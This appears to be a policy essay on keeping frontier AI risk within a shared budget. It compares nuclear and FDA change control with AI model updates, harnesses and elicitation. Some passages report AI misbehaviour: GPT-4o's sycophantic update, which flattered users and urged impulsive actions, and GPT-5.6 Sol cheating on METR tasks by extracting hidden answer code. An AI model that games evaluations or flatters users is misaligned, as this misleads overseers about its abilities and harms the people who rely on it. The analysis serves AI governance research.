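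The criterion for the radiation dose from accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand limits repeated increases particularly well. The owner may raise the calculated dose without asking the regulator, but by at most 10 per cent of the gap between the current figure and the legal limit. If the dose is 2 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25, the gap is 23 and the owner may add up to 2.3. If the dose is 4 and the limit is 5, the owner may add only 0.1.

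The allowance shrinks with each step because it is calculated from the latest figure. Ten steps of the largest permitted size would take the dose from 2 rem to about 17, and twenty would take it to about 22. The dose would never reach 25, whereas a fixed allowance of 2.3 would take it there in ten steps. In the AI example, developer A starts with an estimated risk of 2 and a share of 4, so the same rule would let it add 0.2, then 0.18, and so on. But A's risk estimate would have to be precise enough to distinguish 2 from 2.2, and measurements of AI capability, let alone risk, are far less certain than that.

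The calculation also has to stay up to date. NRC staff cautioned in a draft of *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) that the nine criteria would need support from other controls, such as a programme to keep equipment reliable. They expected to need further guidance on maintaining the risk assessments.

The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give calculated risk a larger role at existing plants too. Owners could use risk calculations to show that a change adds no more than a minimal risk and therefore needs no approval. According to a letter from the NRC's expert advisory committee, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the core damage frequency, and the plant's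 total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000.

The second condition closes the gap in the example of the 60 changes. A plant that started at 5 in 100,000 could make about a hundred changes of nearly the maximum size, and after that it could make no more, however small. The committee broadly supported the proposal, but pointed out that using risk models this way raises questions about their quality and about what happens when an owner updates a model after approval. It also warned that removing detailed rules could accidentally create new weaknesses.

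### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical software raises a different problem because the maker may want to keep training a program on new data. A program that marks possible bleeding on brain scans, for example, may improve as the maker trains it on more scans. Under the usual rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

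The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends, such as retraining the program to reduce false alarms. The second is a protocol for gathering data, retraining the program, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks chosen beforehand. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers the combined effect of the changes.

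Suppose the brain-scan program finds 90 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy scans. Its plan allows retraining as long as the new version does at least as well on both counts when tested on scans not used in training. Under the plan, the maker can release a version to hospitals if it finds 93 per cent and wrongly flags 8 per cent, but not if it finds 95 per cent and wrongly flags 12 per cent, even if some doctors would prefer that version.

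The fixed pass marks prevent small losses from adding up. If the plan compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could reduce detection from 90 to 80 per cent. Risk could build up in the same way if an AI developer compared each new model's risk only with that of the previous model.

Some changes fall outside any such plan. The maker would need a new submission to use the program for finding tumours, because that is a new medical purpose. It would generally also need one to change the plan itself, for example to lower a pass mark that an update had missed. The FDA is approving a range of possible future versions, which is reasonable only if the range is narrow enough to assess from the start.

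### Applying these methods to a frontier model

Both methods need a documented baseline, a calculation or test that the holder can repeat, control over the changes, and a regulator that can refuse them.

A frontier developer could document part of its baseline more easily than a nuclear plant's owner can. The developer can store an exact copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, while the owner has to keep checking that the plant's risk model still matches the ageing equipment. The developer's baseline would also have to include the safeguards, tools and conditions of use, since the risk estimate depends on them.

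Repeating the risk calculation for an AI model is much harder. A developer can run the same tests on every new version, but no established risk model converts the scores into a probability of catastrophe. Reactor engineers can trace how a different valve affects each accident sequence. According to the NRC, fewer uncertainties matter when engineers calculate only the change in risk, because a change to the plant affects only part of the risk model. Retraining an AI model can alter many of its abilities at once, so a developer can't assume that the rest of the old risk estimate still holds.

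The medical method would be useful for routine updates to AI models, and it requires no estimate of the probability of disaster. A developer could promise to release an update only if the safeguards still blocked a set percentage of harmful requests and the model stayed below set scores on tests of dangerous skills. But a plan broad enough to cover a major new model would probably be too broad for a regulator to assess. The brain-scan program has one purpose, and doctors can establish whether a patient was bleeding. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and passing tests for known dangers provides little evidence about dangers nobody thought to test for.

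Control over changes is the need a frontier developer is least able to meet. A plant's owner decides whether to remove the concrete wall and can evaluate the change first. An AI developer decides when to release a model, but other people can build new tools around it or find a way past its safeguards without telling anyone. If the developer has published the weights, others can also retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A prior-approval rule does not cover these changes, because the licence holder never proposes them.

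Finally, the NRC withholds approval until it has reasonable assurance that the public will be adequately protected, and the FDA can reject a device or its plan. AI developers mostly set and enforce their own thresholds. The power to refuse approval is the easiest missing piece to supply, because legislators could give it to a regulator. But the regulator would struggle to use it well without a credible risk estimate.

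Practice in nuclear power and medical software therefore answers only part of the objection. It offers good models for controlling planned, limited updates if the developer can test for the relevant harm, but much less for handling a broad jump in capability or changes made by outsiders.

### Why controlling changes does not reassign shares

Even if a frontier developer met all four needs, a shared risk budget would also require a limit on total risk, divided among developers. The NRC's guideline of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to each reactor separately. If a country with 100 reactors at that level built another 100 like them, it would expect two core damage accidents a century instead of one, and the guideline would not require any existing plant to reduce its risk. A plant also cannot take on more risk because another plant is below the guideline. The FDA likewise judges each device by its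 own benefits and risks, without dividing a national total among manufacturers.

The closest thing to reassignment happens within a single plant, where an owner may combine several changes in one request so that reductions in risk offset increases elsewhere. The NRC restricts such trades. An owner should not accept more risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. Otherwise, an owner could offset a well-understood increase with a reduction that comes mainly from the less certain parts of the risk model.

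Suppose the authority in the AI example adopts change control but never checks the total. It lets each developer raise its limit by 10 per cent whenever the developer presents good evidence that its own increase is small. After one round, the limits are 4.4, 3.3 and 2.2, which add up to 9.9 and use almost all of the reserve. After a second round, they add up to 10.89, which exceeds the authority's risk budget of 10 even though each request was acceptable by itself. To stay within the budget, the authority would have had to refuse at least one developer or reduce another's share.

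## Frequent updates and replacement of models

In the example, the share holders are companies. An authority might prefer to give each model its own share, much as a railway authority sets a rate for each hazard, because evaluators test models rather than companies. It would then have to know which model holds a share and when that model has become a different one. Developers can change their models in at least four ways:

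| Change | What the developer does | Effect on a share assigned to "the model" |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Releases a new model and withdraws the old one | The share has no holder until the authority decides whether the successor inherits it, and the old estimate does not describe the successor |
| Addition | Releases a new model and keeps the old one running | The old model keeps its share, the new one has none, and the total risk may rise |
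| Same-name update | Changes a model but not its name | The holder looks the same, but the estimate describes an earlier version |
| Continual learning | Lets a model's weights change while people use it | The estimate goes out of date gradually, with no release to mark the change |

Assigning the share to the developer, as in the example, avoids the naming problem because every model A runs counts towards A's 4 units. The authority still needs a new estimate when those models change enough to affect it.

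### Eleven model names in five months

Anthropic sells its Claude models in several tiers. Fable is the most capable on general sale, followed by Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Mythos is for approved organisations only. Between June and November 2026, the company released models under 11 names on eight dates:

| Date in 2026 | Released |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 |
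| 1 September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |

Four of the dates come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), *Claude Platform release notes* and *Announcements*. For those four, the earliest retirement date in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is exactly one year after launch, and the same interval is assumed for the other four.

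Anthropic made eight releases in 22 weeks, an average of 22 days apart. Evaluators may need longer than that to test a single model. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks. A developer can test several models in parallel before releasing them, but an authority with one team that tested them in sequence would need 32 weeks for the eight releases.

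Counting names also overstates the number of distinct models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. An authority that identified holders by their weights would therefore give the two one share between them, even though a Mythos user can do things that Fable's safeguards block.

Competitors may release new models at almost the same time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days. If A, B and C released models that close together, the authority would need to check all three of its estimates in the same fortnight.

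### Successors that leave the old model running

Anthropic keeps some models available after releasing their successors, so a plan that assumes each new model replaces the old one would stop counting the old model's risk too early. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models and two more marked for retirement but not yet switched off. It had launched at least 15 models during the year and retired eight. Fable 5 already had two successors, but Anthropic did not plan to retire it before June 2027, so three generations of Fable will overlap for at least seven months.

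The number of models in use settles at roughly the release rate multiplied by how long each model stays in use. Sonnet 4.5 lasted about 14 months. A developer that released one model a month and kept each for 14 months would eventually run 14 at once.

A model may be retired on different dates for different platforms and users. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Opus 4.6 on 1 September 2026, while Anthropic planned to keep that model on its own platform until at least February 2027. GitHub also let individual subscribers with annual plans keep Sonnet 4.6 after withdrawing it from everyone else. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to programmers on request.

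Some of this overlap is deliberate. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Fable 5.2 can pass simpler tasks to smaller models, and that those models can consult it on difficult ones. Launching a top model may therefore increase use of the models below it.

The risk a new model adds depends on who uses it. Suppose A's 2 units all come from one model, and A launches a second that would carry a risk of 2.5 by itself. If every user moves to the new model, A's risk becomes 2.5. If the old model keeps its users and the new one attracts a separate, equally risky group, the total is 4.5, which exceeds A's share of 4. The real figure probably lies in between. Attackers who can already use the stronger model gain little from the weaker one, unless the weaker model's safeguards are easier to get past.

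That exception could matter a lot when many models are available. If a trick had a 1 per cent chance of getting past each model's safeguards, and the safeguards failed independently, an attacker who tried it on 16 models would have a 15 per cent chance of finding one where it worked. Models from one developer probably share many weaknesses. If so, 15 per cent is too high, but a trick that works on one model is more likely to work on the others.

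### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how much a model can change without getting a new name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update the company rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

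The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. In this kind of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards the kind that score well. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update based on the positive results. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the decision had been a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version the next day, which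 took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, but it said it would now announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

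Sycophancy is far less serious than the catastrophe in the example, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update made the model more useful for purposes such as building weapons. The case is still a problem for anyone who wants to track risk by model name. For several days, a very large number of people used a model that behaved differently from the one they knew, and its name didn't indicate the change. In the earlier example of 60 changes to a nuclear plant, the owner could at least calculate a small increase in risk for each change. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked like an improvement, and the problem seems to have come from combining them.

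The EU code (Samwald et al., July 2025) would not necessarily have caught such an update. It requires a full risk assessment before a developer releases a deliberate change, but only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the change materially undermines its case for the model's safety. A developer that expects a subtle effect could honestly conclude that it has no such grounds.

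### Models that learn while people use them

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before testing and releasing it, so the tested model is also the one people use until the next update. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models instead kept learning from their users, which would change their weights. Nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. By contrast, a chatbot that remembers someone's name only looks up stored text, and the developer can delete any stored text that is harmful.

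The essay's example is a coding assistant that at first refuses to write malicious software. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, it will gradually refuse less often, even without an attack or a decision by the developer. The weights that store new knowledge also store the model's safety training, so further learning can overwrite that training.

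To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the assistant complies with 1 in 100 harmful requests when evaluators test it, and this rate grows by 3 per cent a week. After 24 weeks, it would comply with about 2 in 100. If risk rises in proportion, a margin of 2 would be used up in under six months. No single week's increase would look alarming, and evaluators would need more than a million test requests for each version to reliably distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from 1.03 per cent.

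One remedy in the essay is a drift bound, which limits how far a model may move from its tested state before it must be tested again. As with the fixed pass marks for medical software, the developer would have to measure this from the original version rather than the previous one. Constant testing has a drawback, because a model that learns from every interaction may also learn to pass the tests.

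This is still mostly a concern for the future. According to the essay, written in January 2026, continual learning had not arrived at scale for frontier models and was probably some way off.

### Small steps away from an assessed model

With a new release every three weeks, repeating every part of an assessment would be wasteful when a model barely differs from one already assessed. The EU code has a rule for such cases. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few that provide the most advanced models.

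Under the rule, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It judges each type of risk separately, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, quick benchmarks. The developer may disregard negligible measurement error and minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
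3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer also has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its use of the rule to the AI Office, the EU body that receives its reports. In return, it can skip independent outside evaluation for that risk and does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. It still has to do the rest of the assessment.

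These conditions rule out large jumps in capability. Anthropic called Opus 5 a "step-change improvement" over Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 could hardly serve as its reference. The rule suits smaller models better. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than the Opus models of the time, so an assessed Opus model could plausibly be its reference for cyberattacks.

The choice of benchmarks matters because a model could become much better at cyberattacks while its general scores hardly move. The official text specifies only "relevant" benchmarks. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the code's vice-chairs, has stricter wording that covers both general and risk-specific abilities, but Zacherl tells readers to rely on the official version.

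A run of small steps is harder to rule out. Suppose each new model is 5 per cent riskier than the last, and the developer considers every increase minor. After 15 models, the risk has slightly more than doubled:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

At one model every 22 days, 15 models take 11 months and use up a margin of 2. If the developer had compared each of them with the first model, it would have found a 16 per cent increase by the third and 28 per cent by the fifth, which would be hard to call minor.

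Whether the code permits the chain depends on which models can serve as references. A reference must have been on the market before the code's publication, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. The code is not explicit about whether a model that used the exemptions has completed the full assessment, but one passage implies that it has not. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process for the model that relied on it. On this reading, the second model in the chain has not completed the full assessment and could not be the reference for the third.

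That seems the better reading, and it stops the chain after one step. But a developer could argue in good faith that a model completes the process by meeting every requirement that still applies to it after exemptions. Adding one sentence to the code would settle which reading applies.

The stricter reading prevents drift but does not limit the number of models. The rule compares single versions, regardless of how many similar models the developer already offers. If A ran five models, each exactly as risky as the assessed one and each with its own users, A's risk would be five times the original estimate, even though no model had become more dangerous. Like the NRC's guideline for reactors, the code does not limit total risk.

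### Updates that make models safer

Updates can also reduce risk, and some developers report that theirs do. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 misbehaved less often overall than Sonnet 4.6. Goel reports that Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 matched or outperformed recent versions on most measures of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developer intends. Its safeguards in cybersecurity and biology were as robust as before and blocked fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o was also a rapid change, and a rule requiring four weeks of review for every change would have left the sycophantic version in use for a month.

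The number of releases therefore can't show whether a developer has exceeded its share. After eight releases, A's risk might be 1, 2 or 5. Frequent releases mainly make the January estimate less useful, because it describes fewer and fewer of the models people are using.

A safer model can still increase total risk if people use it more. Sonnet 5 was also better than its predecessor at reasoning and using tools, and Anthropic made it the default for users on its free plan. If a new model is 25 per cent less risky per use but people use it twice as much, its total risk is 1.5 times the old model's. A's total would then rise from 2 to 3, which is still within its share but leaves a much smaller margin.

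An authority could let developers make some changes immediately and assess them afterwards. It would need to choose those changes by their effect on the model rather than by the developer's intent, since OpenAI also intended its April update as an improvement. Returning to an earlier version is the easiest change to allow, because the authority already has a risk estimate for it. That estimate may need adjusting if people have since found new ways to use that version.

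## Capability gains without a new model

Developer A's risk can rise even if it releases nothing all year and keeps running the model that evaluators tested in January, because what a model can do also depends on how people use it and what they connect it to.

An AI system can become more capable without any change to its model's weights. A web browser lets the model look up facts that its training did not cover. A better prompt can make it work through a problem step by step instead of guessing. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is software around the model that can store notes, split up a long job or feed the result of one step into the next. Users can also pay for more computation, by letting the model reason for longer or by asking for a hundred answers and keeping the best. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, does change the weights, but it costs far less than training a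 new model. Evaluators use the same techniques for elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of.

The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64 per cent:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The user has to be able to recognise the right answer, for example because the program runs or the password works.

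Scaffolding may even add abilities that the model lacks. A model that reasons only briefly before answering can do a limited amount of step-by-step computation, while a program that calls it repeatedly and stores the results can carry out a long search. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that, if an unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true, some of these searches are impossible for any model limited to short reasoning. In its experiments, models trained to work without the scaffold performed worse than the scaffolded model of the same size, although larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap.

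### What an enhancement is worth in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called these techniques post-training enhancements and tried to compare them in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent a very different improvement from ten on a general knowledge test, so the researchers converted both gains into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

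Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement. Without the enhancement, the developer would have had to use a larger amount, C′, to reach the same score. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

In one experiment, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the model checked them and chose which one to submit. A model with 6 billion parameters did better this way than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters and no checker. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (the increase in training compute needed for the same improvement) was more than 26.

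The review covers five types of enhancement, with one example of each below:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as part of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Model learns to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on some benchmarks | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | User asks for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
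| Scaffolding | Agent explores several courses of action and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | Checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

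Most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Running costs could be much higher, but someone who needs only one success may be willing to pay 80 times the usual price.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments. Those results often gave only a lower bound, and researchers who propose a technique tend to pick benchmarks that show it at its best. The measure also becomes unreliable where extra training barely helps. They estimated 1.2 million for a model that was fine-tuned on scientific texts and then took a majority vote among its answers, and they acknowledged that some of their figures looked implausible. They also suspected that the gains from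 several techniques do not simply multiply.

The techniques they reviewed are now several years old, and the numbers may not hold for today's much larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the same measure for improvements in training methods and allows the gain to vary with the amount of compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements triple efficiency each year. An authority couldn't convert either the gains or the yearly rate into units of risk, because risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to training compute.

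### Larger budgets and better harnesses

Newer studies measure some of these gains directly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It gave the models far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than most published tests allow. The models could also submit an answer repeatedly, and the harness summarised their earlier work when it became too long.

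On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 12 percentage points on average, though the test used only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, also rose 12 points compared with its usual budget. Scores on two software benchmarks and a medical one rose by about a point or less.

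The hacking exercises are more worrying for a risk budget. All ten models tested on a set of 71 exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the study could not establish how well any of them might do with more. Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets and solved harder tasks. A test with a small, fixed token budget could therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

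Changing an AI system's harness can matter as much as changing its model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for xAI's Grok 4 on a software benchmark when xAI's own harness replaced a public one. On a related benchmark, six leading models using the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other.

Stronger models may need less help of this kind. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-4o's software scores range from 23 to 39 per cent depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73 to 78 per cent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), by the model's developer DeepSeek, reports that the model performed robustly in eight harness configurations. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) set out to test whether the most capable models show smaller gaps.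 It cites an older Claude model that scored 33 per cent on a software benchmark with weak elicitation and 62 per cent with strong elicitation.

Some of the differences are noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test had only 15 tasks, and rerunning another model with nothing changed moved its score by 0.13. How consistently different harnesses rank the same models also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the reliability of these rankings was 0.15 on one benchmark and 0.85 on another.

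### One model, two scores

The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

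| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

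The harnesses differ in what Astra can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter. At maximum effort, the whole test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

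More computation may explain some other gains. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model, and the scaffolds with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The paper calls extra computation a plausible but unproven cause, because an agent that gets further in a game also has more opportunity to run up costs.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses and published the results together, so the difference between its two scores does not show progress over time. Measuring progress requires testing both the earlier and later models in the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness,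 where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The score rose about eightfold in that harness, but the mixed comparison makes the increase almost thirteenfold.

OpenAI had already shown in July how much the harness mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make a large effect credible.

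ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because it can then compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But the higher score is more relevant to an authority that wants to estimate risk, because the authority needs to know what users can do, and OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

### Gains made and gains found

Suppose that in July, evaluators raise their estimate of A's risk from 2 to 5. This is a gain made if someone has just invented a technique that nobody could have used before. In that case, A's risk was 2 until July, well within its share of 4, and the new technique used up the whole margin at once. It is a gain found if the evaluators tried a technique that users had all along. A's risk was then already 5 in January, and A has been over its share since the first day.

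If the gain is made halfway through the year, the public faces 3.5 units of risk over the year, because the rate is 2 for the first half and 5 for the second. If the gain already existed and is only found then, the rate was 5 all along, so the public faces 5 units. In the formula for how long a share lasts, finding a gain corrects the starting risk, r, while making one is part of the growth that follows.

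An authority that finds such a gain should also doubt its other estimates. If the evaluators used the same weak harness for B and C and understated their risk by the same factor, the total in January was 11.25 rather than 4.5, and the three developers together had exceeded the budget of 10 from the start.

OpenAI's customers already had the two settings, so the gain from them was discovered rather than created, at least for anyone who had relied on the official harness. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes something closer to a newly created gain. In that study, other AI models designed harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. GPT-5.4-mini could improve its own results somewhat by designing a harness for itself, but stronger models built much better ones. When B releases a stronger model, its users could therefore build better harnesses for A's old model, so B's release could raise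 A's risk.

Risk that was present from the start can be hard to separate from risk that arrived later. A few skilled users may know a technique long before evaluators do, so part of the extra risk was already there and the rest arrives as the technique spreads. The authority would have to find out when each technique became available and to whom, as well as when the test score changed.

### When cheating changes the estimate

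Even with the model and the harness fixed, the estimate can depend on how evaluators score the results. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that harness, where cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

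| How METR treats cheating | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubled every four months, that difference would equal about 18 months of growth. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so they can't support an estimate of 270 hours.

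Neither scoring rule is clearly right for a risk estimate. Someone using a model to break into a computer won't mind if it takes a forbidden shortcut, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate the danger. But a model that finds the answer hidden in a test has not shown that it could do weeks of real work. METR also believes that harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

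METR instead based its conclusion on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. That judgement is sensible, but an authority would struggle to use it to enforce a share of exactly 4 units.

### Testing at full strength before release

A developer could reply that this only calls for better testing, which means using the strongest available techniques before release and leaving a margin for whatever people invent later.

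The EU code already requires something close to this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model and adapting its computation, scaffolding and tools. Their elicitation must at least match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects others to use the model. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured a dangerous skill, an evaluator following these rules could not have relied on Sol's 13.3 per cent, because OpenAI's own products already used the better settings.

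The reply is therefore strong for familiar techniques. Developers also seem to be good at getting the most out of their own models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that company-reported scores are consistently higher than the best results from open-source harnesses, by 2 to 4 per cent for comparable Claude and Gemini models. If outsiders usually get slightly less from a model than its developer did, most later gains on such tasks should be small.

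It is weaker where nobody knows the limit. In the hacking exercises, performance was still rising at 50 million tokens, and a government or criminal group might pay for more tokens. A developer could keep raising the budget until the scores level off, but that becomes expensive, and the next technique may raise the scores again.

The margin has to cover the rest, and developers say little about its size. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if a model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and a dangerous-capability threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. This gives a concrete margin in test scores, but not in risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25 per cent for its account of post-training enhancements. The company had written that "we incorporate this uncertainty into our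 assessments", but did not state the size of the uncertainty or the safety buffer.

Developers report some strong elicitation practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the EU requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scoring based on success within five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These practices help developers find gains from existing techniques during testing, but developers can't use them to determine how much room to leave for techniques that do not exist yet.

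A developer that runs the model on its own computers can make up for some of that uncertainty after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the developer could monitor how people use the model and restrict risky enhancements, which might reduce the margin it needs. The EU code also provides for restricting or withdrawing a model whose risk becomes unacceptable.

None of this works well once the developer has published the weights, because it can no longer recall the copies. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost $50 million. An enhancement costing 1 per cent of that would be $500,000, and one costing 0.01 per cent would be $5,000. Many more people could afford either enhancement than could afford to train such a model, and the original developer could not see what they did.

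For a downloadable model, the margin therefore has to last as long as people might use a copy, not just until the next review. If enhancements improved efficiency threefold a year, they would improve it 27-fold in three years. The danger may level off sooner, because an attacker has little reason to improve an old model if a better one is available with equally weak safeguards. The safeguards in the EU code include staged access, which can mean withholding the weights at first. A developer that did this could see which enhancements people found while it could still withdraw the model, but it would need a margin for later enhancements too.

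### Better scores and greater danger

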